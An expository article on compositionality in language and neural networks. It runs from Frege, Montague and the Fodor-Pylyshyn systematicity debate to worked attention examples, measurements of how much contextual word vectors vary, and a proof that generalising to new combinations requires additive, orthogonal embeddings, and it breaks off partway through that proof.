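# Compositional generalisation and contextual representation in neural networks

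## What it means for a whole to be built from its parts

Compositionality means that the meaning of a whole is determined by the meanings of its parts and the way they combine. The idea comes from the study of language. *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) opens with the example "Jack has more apples than Saturn has rings". Few people have met this sentence before, yet any English speaker understands it straight away. The usual explanation is that the speaker knows the words and the grammar and works out the meaning from them. Psychologists and philosophers have extended this explanation to thought and vision. For example, somebody who can picture a red cube and a blue ball can presumably picture a blue cube.

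Neural networks, the learning systems behind present-day language and image software, do not fit this explanation easily. No one programs a dictionary or a grammar into them. They convert a sentence into lists of numbers, and in the most successful designs the numbers for each word depend on the words around it. Yet they handle many sentences that no one had written before. Compositional generalisation is correct behaviour on new combinations of familiar parts, and researchers disagree about what inside a network produces it.

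### The principle of compositionality and the context principle

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) bases most of the empirical case for compositionality on two observations, productivity and systematicity. Productivity is the observation that people understand an enormous number of complex expressions the first time they meet them, whereas someone who has never come across the word "lugubrious" needs an explanation. Systematicity is the observation that a speaker who understands "the dog is asleep" and "the cat is awake" can generally also understand "the dog is awake". Both arguments are inferences to the best explanation, so a better explanation would defeat them. Systematicity also has unclear limits, since it is not obvious that everyone who understands "within an hour" and "without a watch" also understands "within a watch".

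The principle of compositionality is often called Frege's principle, after the German logician Gottlob Frege. Scholars have long debated whether he held it, partly because in *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884) he stated what looks like the opposite, the context principle that words have meaning only within a complete sentence. The context principle has some merit. Nobody can point at the number four by itself, so a child learns the word "four" from sentences like "Jupiter has four moons".

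The Gradient's *How to Stop Worrying About Compositionality* treats the two principles as incompatible: either the meaning of "dogs sleep" comes from the meanings of "dogs" and "sleep", or their meanings come from the meaning of "dogs sleep". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more careful and convincing account, in which the principles conflict if each is a claim about which meanings come first and explain the others, but need not conflict if each is only a claim about dependence. For example, the meanings of all the sentences containing "conquered" might determine what "conquered" means, while the meanings of "conquered" and the words around it determine what each sentence means.

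A much stronger context principle, on which the meaning of any single sentence determines the meanings of all its words, does face a problem. On one common theory, the meaning of a sentence is the set of possible worlds where it is true, so all necessary truths have the same meaning, the set of all worlds. Every sentence occurs inside some necessary truth, such as "Caesar conquered Gaul or Caesar did not conquer Gaul", so that one set would have to determine the meaning of every sentence in the language.

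The distinction matters for networks, which learn about words from running text much as the child learns "four". A word learned from its contexts may or may not make the same contribution in each new context.

### Montague's formula

The logician Richard Montague gave compositionality its modern mathematical form in 1970. Write m(s) for the meaning of an expression s, and suppose that s divides into a left part and a right part. Murty and colleagues put Montague's requirement like this:

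m(s) = φ(m(left part), m(right part))

Here φ is some function that takes two meanings and returns a third. In their example, *red apples are delicious*, the words combine into phrases and the phrases into the sentence:

m(*red apples*) = φ(m(*red*), m(*apples*))

m(*are delicious*) = φ(m(*are*), m(*delicious*))

m(*red apples are delicious*) = φ(m(*red apples*), m(*are delicious*))

Montague's version is more general. It requires every grammatical rule F that builds an expression from k parts to have a matching operation G on meanings, such that m(F(e₁, …, eₖ)) = G(m(e₁), …, m(eₖ)). Mathematicians call such a structure-preserving map a homomorphism.

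The formula works only if the meaning of a part does not depend on what lies outside that part. Suppose *red apples* meant one thing before *are delicious* and another before *fell off the cart*. The function φ receives only m(*red*) and m(*apples*), so it cannot return two different meanings unless m(*red*) or m(*apples*) also changes. But then the meanings of individual words depend on the outside context too, and a term such as m(*red*) no longer refers to a single meaning. Murty and colleagues call the required property contextual invariance.

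Semanticists can allow for context by making meaning relative to it. "I conquered Gaul" makes a different claim when Caesar says it than when Cicero does. For each context of use, the meaning of the whole in that context depends on the meanings of the parts in that same context. This is still a principle of compositionality, but it no longer requires words to have fixed meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Compositionality* states explicitly that the explanation of productivity and systematicity relies on both compositionality and the separate assumption that most words keep their meanings across contexts. If "context" may include the other words of the sentence, the relativised principle rules out very little.

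Many ordinary expressions are hard to explain as built from the meanings of their parts. "Mary kicked the bucket" can mean that Mary died, which doesn't follow from the meanings of "kick" and "bucket". The linguist Ray Jackendoff estimated that English has about twenty-five thousand idioms. A defender of compositionality can treat each idiom as one long word, but that is hard to reconcile with "pull legal strings", an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science in which "legal" modifies something inside the idiom.

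Pronouns pose a different problem. In "The kitten is sleeping quietly. She had a long day", a reader can't tell from the second sentence alone who had the long day. The linguist Barbara Partee found a subtler example. "I dropped ten marbles and found all but one of them" is true in the same circumstances as "I dropped ten marbles and found nine of them", but a speaker can comfortably continue with "It is probably under the sofa" only after the first. So sentences with the same truth conditions can still differ in how they affect the next sentence.

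Ambiguous words also complicate compositionality. In "I saw a crane pick up a steel beam", a listener can tell from the end of the sentence that the crane is a machine. Semanticists usually answer that English has two words spelled "crane", that each yields a compositional sentence, and that choosing between them depends on world knowledge, which falls outside the theory of meaning. This separation is reasonable in linguistics but harder to apply to a network, which must also choose between the words and does so with the same numbers that represent their meaning.

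### Why "a function of its parts" is a weak condition

Montague's formula on its own rules out almost nothing, because φ can be any function.

Wlodek Zadrozny proved in 1994 that any assignment m of meanings to strings of words, however chaotic, can be replaced by a compositional assignment μ that preserves the original meanings. For any strings s and t, μ(s followed by t) = μ(s)(μ(t)), so the new meanings combine by a single rule. Also, μ(s)(s) = m(s), so the old meanings can always be recovered. Each new meaning is a function that contains enough information to produce the right result for whatever string comes next. Theo Janssen had shown in 1983 that any assignment can also be made compositional by keeping the meanings and replacing the grammar.

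A made-up language from the philosopher Zoltán Szabó shows the weakness of Montague's condition without formal machinery. Crypto-English is exactly like English except that "Elephants are grey" means that Julius Caesar conquered Gaul, and "Julius Caesar conquered Gaul" means that elephants are grey. Intuitively, this violates compositionality. Yet Crypto-English satisfies Montague's condition whenever English does. It contains no two sentences with the same structure and synonymous parts but different meanings, so there is still a function from parts to wholes, though a perverse one.

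A network's encoder, the part that turns an input into numbers, is by definition a function of the input words and their order (setting aside any deliberate randomness). So is a table that assigns a random list of numbers to every possible sentence. Saying that a network's representation of a sentence is a function of its parts is therefore true but uninformative. The claim becomes informative only when someone restricts the function or the information it can use. Linguists routinely impose such restrictions. Many allow only a handful of combining rules and count each new rule against the theory. For networks, the corresponding step is to choose a specific formula, such as a sum, and measure how well it fits the network's representations.

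### Three claims about vectors

An embedding is the list of numbers, or vector, that a network uses to represent a word, phrase, sentence or image. A word's static embedding is the same in every context, while its contextual representation depends on the surrounding words. Transformers, the dominant network design, incorporate those surrounding words through a mechanism called attention.

Researchers often study what an embedding contains by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from the embedding, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds, the embedding holds that information in an easily readable form, but the network may not use it.

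Much of the work on images concerns dual-encoder models such as CLIP, which embed images and texts separately and compare them by the angle between their vectors. The model's measure of how well a caption fits a photograph therefore depends only on two vectors, each computed without access to the other input.

In a neural network, vectors take the place of meanings, and people who call a network compositional may be making any of three claims.

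- Stable parts: each part keeps the same vector in every context.
- Simple formula: the vector of the whole follows from the vectors of its parts by some simple rule, such as addition.
- Correct behaviour: the system gives the right answers on new combinations of familiar parts.

It is tempting to treat these as one property seen from different sides. But each can hold while the other two fail.

A system can have stable parts without building wholes from them. A mechanical phrase book, for example, could store one fixed vector for each word, along with a table that gives each known sentence an arbitrary vector and a stock reply. The word vectors would never change, but no formula would connect them to the sentence vectors, and the machine would have no reply to a sentence missing from the table.

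The simple formula can hold by construction. Murty and colleagues represent a stretch of text by adding up the contextual vectors of its words, so the vector of the whole is exactly the sum of the vectors of its parts. This is true in every sentence and for every network, including one with random weights that has learned nothing. The word vectors still change from sentence to sentence, and the untrained network gets everything wrong. The more demanding notion of additive decomposition therefore requires the vector of the whole to be a sum of one *fixed* vector per part.

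Even the two together do not guarantee correct behaviour. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, give a toy case in which "dogs" has the vector [2.0, −0.3] and "jump" has [0.6, 1.8], and adding them gives [2.6, 1.5] for "dogs jump". But the order of addition does not affect the sum, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same vector. No later stage of the network could recover from that vector who was chasing whom. This is a failure of binding, the representation of which parts belong together, and it will come up again with colours and shapes in images.

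Correct behaviour without the other two is perhaps the hardest to picture. The notation for chess moves comes close. The line "Nb5" records that a knight moved to the square b5, but it does not record which knight, or from where. Anyone who has followed the game from the start can work that out, and can do so for games they have never seen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that if the meaning of the line is the actual move, then people have a productive and systematic grasp of a notation that is not compositional. (One can rescue compositionality by giving "N" a hidden reference to a particular knight, at the price of a symbol whose meaning changes from line to line.)

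A system can handle every new sentence correctly even if its vectors are not composed in any simple way. We could add a step to such a system that scrambles all its vectors with a cipher whose key depends on the whole sentence, and a later step that reads the key and unscrambles them. The system's answers would not change, but between the two steps no word would have a stable vector, and no simple formula would describe how the vectors combine.

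The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science similarly separates process compositionality, where a system carries out the compositional computation, from state compositionality, where an analyst could describe the structure that way, and outcome compositionality, where only the inputs and outputs look compositional. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, distinguish systematic behaviour from systematic representations and warn against inferring either from the other. A network may have well-structured vectors in one component but lose the benefit because a later component garbles them. Good results may also come from a shortcut. For example, comparative psychologists used a matching task to test whether animals grasp the relation "same or different", until Mike Young and colleagues showed that some animals were solving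 it by responding to how varied a set of items was.

Combinations can also be new to different degrees. Vegner and colleagues use a scale that Robert Hadley proposed in 1994. A system with weak systematicity can process "Mary loves John" if it has already seen "Mary" as a subject and "John" as an object in other sentences. A system with strong systematicity can also process words in grammatical positions where it has never seen them. Hadley thought that only strong systematicity came close to what people do, so success on "unseen sentences" may mean a lot or very little, depending on how those sentences differ from the ones the system has already seen.

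### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

The modern argument about neural networks and compositionality started in 1988 with Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They argued that connectionist models, as neural-network models of the mind were then called, could not explain how people think, except perhaps as an account of the hardware that thought runs on.

Fodor and Pylyshyn started from systematicity. Nobody meets native English speakers who can say that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John. If people learned English by memorising a huge phrase book, there would be such speakers, because a person can learn any page without the rest. Fodor and Pylyshyn held that thought is systematic too, so anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They explained this by proposing that the two thoughts consist of the same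 parts, arranged differently, and that each part contributes approximately the same thing to both.

Connectionist networks, as Fodor and Pylyshyn described them, had no such parts. One node might stand for "P and Q" and another for "P and Q and R", but the labels were only for the human observer, and nothing about the first node required the second to exist. A designer could build a network that drew the obvious conclusion from premises with one, three or five clauses but failed on premises with two, four or six. Minds do not have gaps like that, and Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted a theory that explained why.

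This argument starts from correct behaviour and concludes that the system has something like stable parts and a rule for combining them. It is not refuted by the fact that the three claims are independent. Fodor and Pylyshyn could accept that the ciphered system is possible and still ask why evolution or training would reliably produce systematic behaviour unless the system's representations shared parts. But they needed to give a reason to think that only shared parts could make that outcome reliable.

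The connectionist Paul Smolensky denied that parts need to be stable. He suggested that comparing "can with coffee" and "can without coffee" would give quite a different representation of "coffee" than comparing "man with coffee" and "man without coffee", and that the various representations would share only a family resemblance. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that we can infer that turtles are slower than Ferraris from the premises that turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris. If "slower than" means something slightly different in each premise, it is hard to see why the conclusion follows. They also thought that people overestimate how much word meanings shift. Context seems to change the meaning of "chicken" between "feed the chicken" and "chicken to eat", but if "feed the" could make a word for a food refer to an animal, "feed the veal" ought to sound fine.

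Replies since then have gone in roughly three directions. Some hold that networks can do without symbols altogether. The best-known philosophical defence of networks along these lines is *Connectionism and compositionality* (Chalmers, 1993). Chalmers pointed out that the 1988 argument, as written, starts from networks that give each concept a single node and extends its conclusion to all networks. But everyone agrees that a network can implement a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and that a Turing machine can support compositional meanings. So the general conclusion is false, and the faulty step is probably the move from single-node networks to those that spread a concept over many units.

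Chalmers also argued that the context-dependence Fodor and Pylyshyn had regarded as a defect was part of the solution. If each concept is tied to its own fixed node, "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" activate the same nodes, so their representations are identical. The network can distinguish the sentences if the representation of "John" varies with its place in the sentence. He conceded that such variation makes compositional structure possible but does not ensure it.

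Another view is that networks succeed because they implement symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn were happy with this, since the symbolic theory would still explain thought and the network would only be a description of the machinery. Chalmers answered that even if this view were true, it would not be a serious objection to connectionism as a theory of mind.

McCoy and colleagues use experiments on large language models to defend a view between these two, that trained networks approximate symbols. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) also expect the truth to lie between implementing symbols and eliminating them.

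The behavioural evidence has changed a great deal since 1988. Griffiths and colleagues report that about 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, a 2019 language model, had syntactic structures found nowhere in its training data. They add that people also follow rules imperfectly, and conclude that a gap between networks and humans remains but is smaller than ever. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) disagree in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*. They re-examined a model that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had trained specifically to combine familiar pieces in new ways, and found that it performed poorly on rules even slightly different from those in its training.

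Part of this disagreement is over which question to ask. Fodor and Pylyshyn made a claim about representations, as Vegner and colleagues stress, but most tests since then have measured behaviour. A counterexample to the 1988 argument would be a network that behaved systematically on a test that really demanded it, but demonstrably lacked systematic representations. No one has yet shown such a network. It would also trouble linguists, because if a machine can understand new sentences without building them from stable parts, then people's ability to understand new sentences is weaker evidence that they build them from stable parts.

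## How attention changes a word's vector with its context

A transformer looks up a static vector for each token (a word or a piece of a word) in a table and adds information about the token's position. Without further computation, "bank" would have the same vector in a sentence about withdrawing money as in one about a swimmer by a river. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which uses this example, describes such a vector as a blend that fits neither meaning well. Attention separates the two meanings by giving "bank" a different vector in each sentence.

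### One attention step by hand

The network multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get the token's query, key and value vectors. It then updates the vector x of a token t as follows.

1. It scores every token by taking the dot product of t's query with that token's key, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. (Real transformers also divide the score by a constant.)
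2. It turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, using the softmax function: raise e to the power of each score, then divide by the total.
3. It multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results.
4. It adds this weighted sum to t's own vector.

In symbols, with q, k and v for query, key and value:

new xₜ = xₜ + Σₛ αₜₛ vₛ, where αₜₛ = exp(qₜ·kₛ) / Σᵣ exp(qₜ·kᵣ)

Training fixes the matrices, but the network computes the weights α afresh for every text.

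A toy example with two-number embeddings shows how context changes the vector for "bank". The embeddings are bank = (1, 1), river = (2, 0) and savings = (0, 2). The queries, keys and values all equal the embeddings, and there is no scaling. In "river bank", the score of "bank" with "river" is 1×2 + 1×0 = 2, and its score with itself is 1×1 + 1×1 = 2. Equal scores give equal weights of ½, so the weighted sum is ½(2, 0) + ½(1, 1) = (1.5, 0.5). Adding this to the original embedding (1, 1) gives "bank" the new vector (2.5, 1.5). In "savings bank", the same arithmetic gives (1.5, 2.5).

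How much "river" contributes to the new vector for "bank" depends on the other words in the phrase. In "river bank", it contributes ½(2, 0) = (1, 0). In "old river bank", with old = (1, 1), the score of "bank" with "old" is also 2, so each of the three words gets a weight of ⅓ and the contribution of "river" drops to (⅔, 0). The vector for "river" and its score with "bank" are unchanged, but adding "old" increases the total in the softmax's denominator.

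| Phrase | Weight on each word | Contribution of the middle or first noun | New vector for "bank" |
|---|---|---|---|
| river bank | ½ | (1, 0) | (2.5, 1.5) |
| savings bank | ½ | (0, 1) | (1.5, 2.5) |
| old river bank | ⅓ | (⅔, 0) | (2.33, 1.67) |

Subtraction does not recover a fixed contribution from "river" either. On its own, "bank" becomes (2, 2), and putting "river" in front shifts it by (0.5, −0.5). In "old bank", "bank" also becomes (2, 2), but inserting "river" before it shifts it by only (0.33, −0.33).

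How much this dilution matters depends on the attention head. Each layer runs several heads side by side, and each head is a copy of the attention step with its own matrices. The dilution is worst when a few words share all the weight. In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Gibson (2025) studies heads that spread their weight widely and respond only weakly to content, and argues that their softmax denominators stay stable as long as the text draws on the same mix of words. In such a head, one extra adjective would hardly matter, and a word in a given position would contribute nearly the same amount each time.

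### Layers, feedforward steps and direction

After attention, each layer applies a feedforward step to every token's vector separately. This step multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. One common non-linear function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. For example, a unit that computes max(0, x − 3) outputs 0 for an input of 2, but outputs 1 when two such inputs add up to 4. A feedforward step can therefore respond to a combination of inputs when neither has any effect alone.

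The next layer repeats the process on vectors that already contain context. If the toy model works from left to right, "river" can attend only to itself and becomes (4, 0) in the first layer. When we apply the same attention step again, "bank" has a score of 10 with "river" and 8.5 with itself. Because softmax exponentiates the scores, "river" gets about 82% of the weight, and "bank" moves to roughly (6.2, 1.8). The weights were equal in the first layer but differ in the second because the first layer changed the vectors. A large model has dozens of layers. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimated the amount of information in the vectors of Llama 3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta. The amount grew with the number of preceding tokens up to a ceiling, which was higher in deeper layers.

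GPT-2 and most later text generators are left-to-right models, in which attention for a token covers only that token and earlier ones. BERT, a 2018 Google model trained to fill in missing words, uses the words on both sides. In the earlier sentence about a crane picking up a steel beam, a left-to-right model computes the vector at "crane" without using "steel beam", so the vector would be the same if the sentence went on to describe a bird laying an egg. Only the vectors of later words can reflect which kind of crane it is. In BERT, the later words can also change the vector at "crane" itself. When examining a left-to-right model's vector for an ambiguous word, it therefore matters whether the clue to its meaning comes before or after the word.

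The direction of attention also affects the overall geometry of a model's vectors. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) compared a Llama model given two-way attention with the one-way original. Contrary to the study's hypothesis, the two-way version's vectors were more similar to one another overall.

### An exact sum with moving terms

There is an obvious objection to all this. Attention and feedforward steps *add* their outputs to a token's vector, so the final vector must be a sum. Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, derived the sum for BERT-style models:

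e = i + h + f + c

Here i comes from the static input vector, h from all the attention steps, f from all the feedforward steps, and c from the network's biases, which are learned constants. In a numerical check, the two sides of the equation matched to within one part in ten million. That every contextual vector is exactly a sum seems to contradict the claim that these vectors don't decompose.

Additive decomposition, as defined earlier, needs one fixed vector for each part of the sentence. These four terms instead belong to parts of the network, and all four depend on context. The input term i keeps its direction for a given word and position, but its length changes because BERT rescales the vector after each step by the spread of its entries, which depends on everything added so far. The attention term is a weighted sum whose weights depend on the other words, and from the second layer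 on, the vectors it sums are already mixed. The biases are constant, but the same rescaling changes how much each contributes. Mickus and colleagues state that the terms are not independent.

One could split the attention term further, into one contribution per word, and the sum would still be exact. The toy case used this split, and the exact contribution of "river" was (1, 0) in one phrase and (⅔, 0) in another.

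The feedforward term is the hardest to analyse. Mickus and colleagues tried to replace each of BERT's feedforward steps with the best-fitting linear map, using almost 900,000 tokens from the proceedings of the European Parliament. The maps left 30% to 60% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer.

The sum is still useful for seeing where a vector comes from. Mickus and colleagues measured each term's share as its dot product with the whole vector, divided by the whole vector's squared length, so that the shares add up to 1. The static input's share dominated at first but fell to 0.045 by the last layer. The feedforward share was 0.4 or more in most layers, and attention's average share never exceeded 0.3. The feedforward steps operate on vectors that attention has already mixed, so attention's low share doesn't mean that context has little influence.

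### How much a static vector explains

The best-known measurement of how much a word's vector changes with context comes from *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019), a study of BERT, GPT-2 and the older ELMo, which has no attention layers. Ethayarajh collected each word's vectors from many sentences and calculated how much of their variance a single direction could explain. After a correction, the average was below 5% in every layer of all three models. Papers still cite this figure, including *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025).

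This figure is easy to overinterpret because it depends heavily on the correction, which subtracts the variance that a single direction explains for randomly chosen words. That amount can be large because contextual vectors tend to lie within a narrow cone. In GPT-2's last layer, the vectors for any two random words point in almost the same direction. Without the correction, GPT-2's average was around 30% for most layers.

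A different calculation, in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (Yamagiwa and Shimodaira, 2024), gives a very different impression. It uses the fact that the average squared length of a word's vectors equals the squared length of their mean plus the variance around it. In BERT's sixth layer, the mean accounted for 83% of the total for "winked" and 49% for "once". But these shares overstate the static vector's contribution because they include whatever all words' vectors have in common.

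The most useful measurement here is R², the share of the variation between tokens that a fixed vector per word accounts for. *Everyone Was Right* (Houghton, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes close to measuring this in six left-to-right models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. It uses 78 words that occur as both noun and verb, such as "walk", and 49 nouns that occur as both subject and object. In the deepest layer, a fixed vector per word accounted for 19% to 38% of the variation. Adding a fixed vector for the grammatical class accounted for another 1% to 3%, and allowing each word its own adjustment for each class added 2% to 8%. The remaining 56% to 72% depended on the particular context.

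So a static vector explains a substantial minority of the variation in these models, though the share shrank as the models grew. For the noun–verb words, it fell from 22% to 20% to 19% in the Pythia models, a family built for research, and from 36% to 31% to 26% in a second family, trained on about as much text as a child encounters. Today's largest models are hundreds of times bigger, too large a jump to extrapolate the trend safely. The vectors of words that switch between noun and verb may also change more with context than those of most words.

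In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that a weighted combination of the vectors of the preceding 500 tokens could reproduce up to 80% of the variance of a token's vector. A fit that uses 500 vectors is quite flexible, and the earlier text may well contain the same word, so this 80% can overlap with the share attributed to the word itself.

Some words' vectors change with context much more than others. In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) put 800 words into the same 128 sentence frames and ran them through ten models, from BERT to one with 32 billion parameters. They also estimated how much information each word carries by itself, from how far it shifts a model's answers to 150 questions. The vectors of words that carried little information varied most from sentence to sentence. Many words fit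 some of the frames badly, so Cho and colleagues repeated the test on grammatical sentences alone. The link between low information and high variation agrees with the contrast between "once" and "winked", and with Ethayarajh's finding that "the", "of" and "to" have some of the most changeable vectors.

That last finding shows that the network doesn't just keep a short list of senses for each word and pick one, because "the" has very few senses.

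Static vectors can be informative even when the static share is small. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) grouped a language model's static input vectors into clusters and found a wide range of semantic information in them. Ethayarajh made one static vector per word from BERT's first-layer vectors, and these beat two standard sets of purpose-built static vectors on most tests of word meaning. Some architectures keep static word vectors by design.

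### Senses, reference and idioms

Contextual vectors help with several of the problems that ambiguous words, pronouns and idioms cause for compositional theories. Mickus and colleagues tested which of the four terms in BERT's sum carries the sense of an ambiguous word. Always guessing a word's most common sense was right 57% of the time, and a classifier that used only the input term did barely better. The attention term gave the best results of the four, and leaving out the feedforward term gave better results than using the whole vector. Information about word senses in BERT therefore seems to come mainly through attention.

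Pronouns depend on context even more. Cho and colleagues put two words side by side, as in "Newton, he", and saved the resulting vector for "he". They then replaced the ordinary vector with this one while the model answered questions, and measured how much its answers changed. "Newton" altered "he" more than it altered "she", and nouns like "student" altered "who" more than "which". Because the experiment replaces the vector, it shows that the changes affect what the model does, which a linear probe could not show. However, word pairs are very different from real conversation, and a preference for matching gender is only one part of working out who "he" refers to.

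Houghton and colleagues note that people must store idioms in some form. In a transformer, the vector at "bucket" can be different when the word follows "kicked the", so the model does not need a separate dictionary entry for "kicked the bucket". A feedforward unit that responds only to the combination could produce this difference.

The network can also use this mechanism to give regular combinations, not just idioms, their own vectors, and Houghton and colleagues found signs that it does. They removed the word's average vector and the general direction separating nouns from verbs from each token's vector. In the largest Pythia model, a linear probe could still tell a word's noun uses from its verb uses 94% of the time, where chance was 50%. So part of what marks "walk" as a verb is specific to that word. Similarly, for whole phrases, span contextual invariance measures how much a phrase's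 vector changes when the network has no access to the words outside it.

### One vector for a sentence or an image

A transformer produces one vector per token, but many applications need one for the whole input. Reducing the token vectors to one is called pooling. Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT adapted for comparing sentences, averages its output vectors by default. CLIP uses the vector at a single position. For a caption, this is the end of the text, the only position where its left-to-right text encoder has the whole caption available. For an image, the transformer versions of CLIP cut the picture into patches and treat them like tokens, so each patch's vector depends on the other patches just as the vector for "bank" depends on "river". They then use the vector of an extra token added to the patches.

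Averaging the word vectors does not restore fixed contributions, even though averaging is linear. In the one-layer, left-to-right version of the toy case, putting "old" in front of "river bank" changes the sum of the word vectors by about (1.71, 2.29), while putting it in front of "savings bank" changes the sum by (2.29, 1.71). The vector for "old" is the same in both phrases because nothing comes before it, but adding "old" changes the vectors of the words after it.

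Building a phrase's vector from static ones remains an alternative, at least for short phrases. In *Comparing Dependency-based Compositional Models with Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Gamallo, de Prada Corral and Garcia (2021) tested a method that combines static vectors along grammatical relations. For "cat" as the subject of "chase", it adds the vectors of all nouns found as subjects of "chase" and multiplies the total, entry by entry, with the vector for "cat". They compared similarity scores for pairs such as "thought stray" and "thought roam" with human ratings. For subject and verb alone, the method and a pooled version of BERT-large both reached a correlation of 0.32. For phrases that also had an object, BERT-large reached 0.56 and the method 0.47. Both fell short of the human benchmarks, which were 0.66 and 0.74 respectively. The grammatical method could handle only fixed sentence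 patterns, whereas BERT accepts any text, which is a large part of why contextual models displaced such methods.

### What training rewards

Language models learn by predicting words. In a left-to-right model, the probability of each possible next word c depends on the final vector h at the current position:

p(c) = exp(w_c·h) / Σ exp(w·h)

Here w_c is a learned vector for the word c, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Training raises the probability of the word that comes next. CLIP's training raises the score of each image with its own caption above its scores with other captions. Both objectives depend only on these probabilities or scores, so two networks that always produce the same outputs have the same training loss, however much their internal vectors differ. The ciphered system described earlier, with its scrambled vectors, would do as well as the original.

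Prediction does force vectors to carry context. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, considers the choice between words of one category, say two nouns that could both come next. If the context affects the choice, the vectors h for that category cannot all be the same. Abrahao proved for the two-way case that they must spread out at least in proportion to the information that the context gives about the choice. In 14 models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, 79% to 91% of the variance near the output lay among vectors that preceded the *same* next word, apart from one anomalous model at 69%. (These groups share the next word and not the current one, so the figures are not comparable with those of Houghton and colleagues.)

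The proof allows vectors to carry the context in different forms, and the sum of a word vector and a context vector might be enough. Houghton and colleagues tested whether training leads to such sums when the data would allow it. They invented a language with 60 word forms and four grammatical classes, in which the form, the class and the context made separate contributions to the next word that were added together before the softmax. Small networks with ReLU units still developed components specific to particular pairs of form and class. In the widest networks, these components made up only about half a percent of the structure due to forms and classes, but they were detectable in 45% of the runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Purely linear networks cannot develop them.

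Training on additive data thus produced almost additive vectors, though the objective did not require it. In the six trained language models, the corresponding components were far larger, at 10% to 25% of that structure for nouns and verbs. Some of the difference must come from the data, because English is not an additive language, but the experiment cannot measure how much.

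## What the theory requires of vectors that generalise to new combinations

A network can predict well using vectors that are not sums of fixed parts. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) proved that, under certain conditions, a network that must also get new combinations right has to use vectors that are sums, with one fixed vector per part. Different kinds of part must also use perpendicular directions. If these conditions are reasonable, the proof gives a reason, missing from Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, why reliable success on new combinations should need shared parts.

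### Four points on a plane

Suppose an image encoder gives each picture of a single object an embedding of two numbers. A blue cube is at (0, 0), a red cube at (1, 0) and a blue ball at (0, 1). We train two linear readouts on these three points, one for colour and one for shape, and leave out the red ball. A linear readout is a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers plus a constant, and its sign gives the answer. In two dimensions, a straight line separates the two answers.

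Many lines separate the red cube from the two blue objects. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error. It tends towards the max-margin solution, the line with the widest gap on either side. For colour this is the vertical line x = 0.5, and for shape the horizontal line y = 0.5.

If the encoder puts the red ball at (1, 1), the point lies to the right of the colour line and above the shape line, so both readouts are correct. If the encoder puts it at (0.4, 0.4), the readouts classify it as a blue cube. The embedding still contains the colour and shape information, because readouts trained on all four points would use the lines x = 0.2 and y = 0.2 and make no mistakes. So a linear probe trained on every combination can succeed on embeddings where a probe trained on fewer combinations would not generalise.

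Changing blue to red adds (1, 0) to the cube's embedding. Additive decomposition predicts that it adds the same to the blue ball's embedding, (0, 1), which would put the red ball at (0, 1) + (1, 0) = (1, 1).

### The grid and the three conditions

Uselis and colleagues describe each input by k concepts, such as colour and shape, with n possible values each. The possible combinations form a grid of nᵏ cells, and a fixed encoder gives each cell one embedding. Training changes only the readouts. This matches how people classify images with CLIP. To check for a cat, they embed the caption "a photo of a cat" and take its dot product with the image's embedding. The caption's vector is a linear readout, and it has to work whatever else is in the image.

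They impose three conditions:

- Divisibility: for every combination of values, some region of the embedding space makes the readouts give that combination as their answer.
- Transferability: readouts trained on any permitted training set classify every cell of the grid correctly.
- Stability: readouts trained on different permitted training sets assign the same probabilities to every input.

Transferability implies divisibility, but divisibility has a consequence of its own for the size of the embedding.

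The main result, Proposition 1, applies to k concepts with two values each and readouts trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss. It covers two rules for which training sets are permitted. The first permits any set of 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, just over half of the total. The second permits only star-shaped sets, which contain one combination and the k combinations that differ from it in a single concept. With ten concepts there are 1,024 possible combinations, so a training set has 513 combinations under the first rule and 11 under the second. With two concepts, both rules permit any three of the four combinations.

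If the three conditions hold under either rule, the embedding z of every combination (c₁, …, cₖ) is a sum,

z(c₁, …, cₖ) = u₁(c₁) + u₂(c₂) + … + uₖ(cₖ)

where uᵢ(cᵢ) is a fixed vector for the value cᵢ of concept i. Also, for any two different concepts i and j,

(uᵢ(1) − uᵢ(0)) · (uⱼ(1) − uⱼ(0)) = 0

so the shift from blue to red is perpendicular to the shift from cube to ball. With ten concepts, 20 vectors therefore determine all 1,024 embeddings.

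### How the proof works

Uselis and colleagues write out the proof for the star-shaped sets.

1. Gradient descent tends towards the max-margin readout. Strictly, only its direction settles, because the weights keep growing. The proof therefore uses the max-margin readout at a standard scale, where the closest training points on either side score exactly +1 and −1.
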